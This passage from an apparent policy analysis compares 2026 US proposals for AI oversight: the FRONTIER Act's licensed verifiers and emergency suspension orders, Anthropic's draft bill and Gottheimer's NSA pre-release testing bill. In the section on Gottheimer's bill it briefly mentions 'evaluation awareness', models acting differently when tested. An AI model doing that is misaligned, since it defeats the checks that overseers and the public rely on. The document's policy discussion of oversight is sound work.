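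The bill forbids developers from tying an annual auditor's fee to the audit's result. It sets no such rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations, which the Under Secretary would have to issue within 180 days. The duty to hire an IVO starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client. This timing avoids the problem the EU faced with biometric systems.

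An IVO gets access on request to unredacted documents, records, staff and systems, and must describe in its report any limits on that access. Under this rule, the report itself would have had to state that SecureBio's access to Astra was short.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will make the recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion on whether that plan is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

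A developer that fails to answer can be liable for up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for a developer that answers but declines to make the corrections, although the regulations could make some of them mandatory.

The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, check on corrections, or respond to a significant change in risk, for example after an incident. The bill doesn't require a different IVO for this, but it should, because an IVO that repeats its own tests will probably repeat its own mistakes.

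The other provision requires the IVO to report within seven days if new information, new abilities or material changes to a model lead it to determine that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. It must also report if its recommended corrections would no longer be enough, or if something the developer told the Under Secretary is no longer accurate, within the same seven days. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

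No other scheme described so far requires the assessor to retract a finding so quickly. But the seven days start at the IVO's determination, not at the change, and section 5 does not require the developer to tell its IVO about a new model. An IVO that checks only twice a year could comply and still retract its finding five months after the change.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but objects that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as the work is done. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep each report and its supporting material for five years, but it does not specify which records a developer must create while training and testing a model.

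### Losing a licence, and immunity from lawsuits

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- The plan it submitted is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified do not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.
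- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its duties under section 5.

An IVO does not lose its licence over a failed model if it identified the weakness in a report, recommended adequate corrections, and can show that the model failed because the developer did not make them. The wording of this ground for revocation is puzzling, since no step in section 5 has an IVO verify an individual model. The regulations would have to settle whether a favourable report on a company counts as verifying every model it has released.

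The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. An IVO that had a licence when it assessed the model can be sued only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases. Under the bill, an IVO that followed the rules cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct. A company that lost only property, even $2 billion of it, would have no claim against the IVO.

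Together, these rules make the licence almost the only thing an IVO can lose. Suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year in profit from one developer, which would switch to a competitor after a harsh report. Its licence is worth $100 million in future profits. If a lenient report carries a 3% chance of revocation, the expected loss is $3 million, so leniency is more profitable. It stops being more profitable only when the chance of revocation rises above 10%.

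Lawsuits could change that calculation, but by less than the size of a catastrophe suggests, because an IVO with $20 million cannot pay $1 billion in damages. Few nonprofits would take on work that could bankrupt them, which is a fair argument for some protection from liability. Compulsory liability insurance, which LawAI proposes for certifiers, would be a middle course.

The exception for failures that an IVO has already reported encourages it to protect its licence by listing every weakness it can think of, while its client would like a short list. They would probably compromise on a long list of minor warnings under a favourable conclusion, which wouldn't help anyone who relies on the report.

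Frequent extra assessments by a second IVO would do the most to correct this. A finding that mitigation was inadequate is enough for revocation, even without a disaster, so a second assessor could expose a lenient report within months. But the Under Secretary may hesitate to revoke a licence if several developers depend on the same IVO. The bill has no equivalent of the EU's rules on what happens to existing certificates when an assessor loses its standing.

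### An emergency order, day by day

Section 8 gives the Secretary of Commerce, rather than the Under Secretary, the power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the bill is law and the triage agent's supplier has released a new model. The supplier's IVO finds that users can get the model to plan and carry out attacks on city water systems, and refers the matter to the Secretary.

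| Day | What happens | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk |
| 10 | The supplier requests a hearing on the last possible day | Nobody has to prove anything yet, and the order stays in force |
| 40 | The Secretary must decide by now | The Secretary must demonstrate that adequate evidence supports the order |
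| 42 | The Secretary issues a final order, which lasts 90 days | The Secretary must make a written finding, with facts and reasons |
| 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed by now at the latest | |
| 50 | The supplier sues in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. | The supplier must show that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful |
| 132 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it | The Secretary must make a new finding on the facts as they are then |

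Before serving a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards.

The deadlines also constrain the government. The provisional order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the decision comes on day 40, the Secretary has five days to issue a final order. If the Secretary does not issue one in time, the suspension ends, and a new provisional order must be based on materially different facts.

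At the hearing, the government bears the burden of proof, the reverse of California's rule for suspended driverless cars. However, the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, decides the case. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". US procurement rules use the same phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof.

In court, the burden shifts to the developer. Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, a judge reviews whether the Secretary considered the relevant facts and gave a rational explanation, but does not make a new decision about whether the model is dangerous. Suing does not pause the order. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, and the losing side has 30 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. The Secretary can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, and each renewal can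 be challenged.

Courts cannot review a provisional order before the final order, except on constitutional claims. The supplier in this example would therefore wait six weeks for a judge to consider whether the Secretary was right. It could at any time ask the Secretary to lift the order, and would get an answer within 14 days. The bill does not specify who bears the burden of proof on such a request, but the order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met.

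This procedure is far more specific than the AI Act's rule on appeals, but here too only the company can use it, so the hospital would have no right to a hearing. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover any version of the model that the software company had fine-tuned for triage. The Secretary could avoid much of this harm by restricting only certain users or uses, as the California DMV did with Waymo.

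The power may be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, so the disaster itself need not be near. A Secretary could argue that any model with a foreseeable and material chance of enabling a major cyberattack already poses such a risk. OpenAI's own Critical cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra would be obvious evidence. A court might read the definition more narrowly, but only after the first six weeks.

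### The June interruption

The government has already taken models offline without any such procedure. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and one from its more powerful Mythos line. Anthropic's account, as reported in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, is that US export controls halted access on 12 June, the government lifted them on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive sensitive American technology, but Anthropic took the models offline for everyone. (Tech Jack Solutions attributed the shutdown to biosecurity powers.)

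Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could have kept the models offline for the same 19 days without any judge reviewing the merits. Anthropic would have gained a written explanation, access to the government's evidence and a hearing. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) stresses that the bill would also make section 8 the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An order that ignored the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately. But because the rule depends on the government's stated reason, officials could try to avoid section 8 by citing concerns about foreign access to the model. The developer would then have to persuade a court that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

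### Anthropic's draft: a judge decides first

Anthropic's own proposal would leave the decision to a court instead of the executive branch. In June, Anthropic asked for governments to be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, but could not halt one itself. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.

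The judge would not defer to Commerce or the independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Commerce would have to make its own detailed case. The judge would also have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

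The evaluators would register with Commerce but not need a licence. They could certify their own qualifications, and Commerce could not set standards for them later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering laboratories the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

Bullock still called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had offered. In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock credits it with better rules on evaluators' access to information. He also sees a case for weaker emergency powers if one doesn't trust the executive, because these are the powers a president could most easily abuse against a disliked company. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced its models offline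 in June.

Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, defended the draft on similar grounds. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody does. He also said the draft would leave export controls in place, so it might not have prevented the June interruption.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz replies that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters would be permanent. He notes that the workplace safety law Cimino cited as a template lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

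That example suggests that the main difference between the two bills is what the government has to prove, rather than speed, since a judge can act within hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, doubt favours the order for the first six weeks, while under Anthropic's draft it favours the developer from the start. When the risk is mass death, the FRONTIER Act has the better starting point, because a laboratory can recover from lost sales. But six weeks is a long time to keep judges out. Allowing a court to review a provisional order after two weeks would weaken the bill's protection only slightly and give a hostile administration much less room to misuse such orders.

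### Gottheimer's bill: the government tests first

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

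| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Gottheimer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Private, with a licence | Private, registered, without a licence | The NSA |
| Who picks the evaluator | The developer | The developer | The law |
| What the evaluator examines | The developer's approach to risk | The developer and its models, periodically | Each covered model before release |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The NSA, through recommendations made before release |

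Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He told CBS News, in *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, that the government itself should approve new models or ask for changes "before they get let out into the wild". The 30 days would include about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the AEF-1 standard suggests for an outside evaluation. A developer also could not choose a more lenient evaluator than the NSA.

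His bill is the only one of the three that makes release depend on a single pre-release evaluation, so it has the weaknesses of all such tests, including evaluation awareness and missed rare failures. The review would also be of limited use to the hospital, because a model that gives terrorists no useful help may still misjudge chest pain.

If the NSA misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. This stops an overworked agency from blocking a release by doing nothing, but models released in the busiest months would get the least scrutiny. If developers submitted 24 models a year and each review took the full 60 days, the NSA would have about four reviews under way at any time. It would need enough specialists for all four and would be competing with the laboratories to hire them.

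### Will there be enough assessors?

The newsletter amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, warns that the FRONTIER Act could create a bottleneck. It compares the bill to requiring an inspection for every new bridge when only three firms may inspect and each appointment takes nine months, a shortage that would effectively ban new bridges.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because no release under the bill has to wait for an IVO, so a shortage of IVOs would delay reports but not model releases. The newsletter itself notes that small laboratories would not need an IVO, and that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of IVOs and the barriers to becoming one.

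A shortage of IVOs could still do damage in other ways. If two IVOs assessed every large developer, a blind spot in one's methods would affect half the industry. The independence requirement will also shrink a field that Fathom's Andrew Freedman estimates has only a few dozen organisations.

Fathom welcomed the bill as the start of a competitive marketplace for verifiers. Competition would help if IVOs competed to find more faults, but developers choose their IVO, and most would rather hire one that finds fewer. The licence sets a minimum standard, which Anthropic's draft lacks. If the Under Secretary assigned IVOs to developers, developers could not choose a lenient one, but the bill does not provide for this.

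### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of the three proposals is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action since the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a vote in December was possible. Gottheimer's bill is also in committee. Anthropic has promised to revise its draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), and Cimino said the company was still considering how to stop laboratories from shopping for lenient evaluators.

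The November elections changed the FRONTIER Act's prospects by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The July version would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's 19 November outline would let stricter state laws survive. She has not released the full text, so the details of licensing and emergency orders could change too.

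Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A new bill would need President Trump's signature, because neither Democratic majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto. His executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government testing and specified that it created no mandatory licensing of new models. He could sign the FRONTIER Act without contradicting that order, because the act licenses assessors rather than models, but Gottheimer's bill would be much harder to reconcile with the order.
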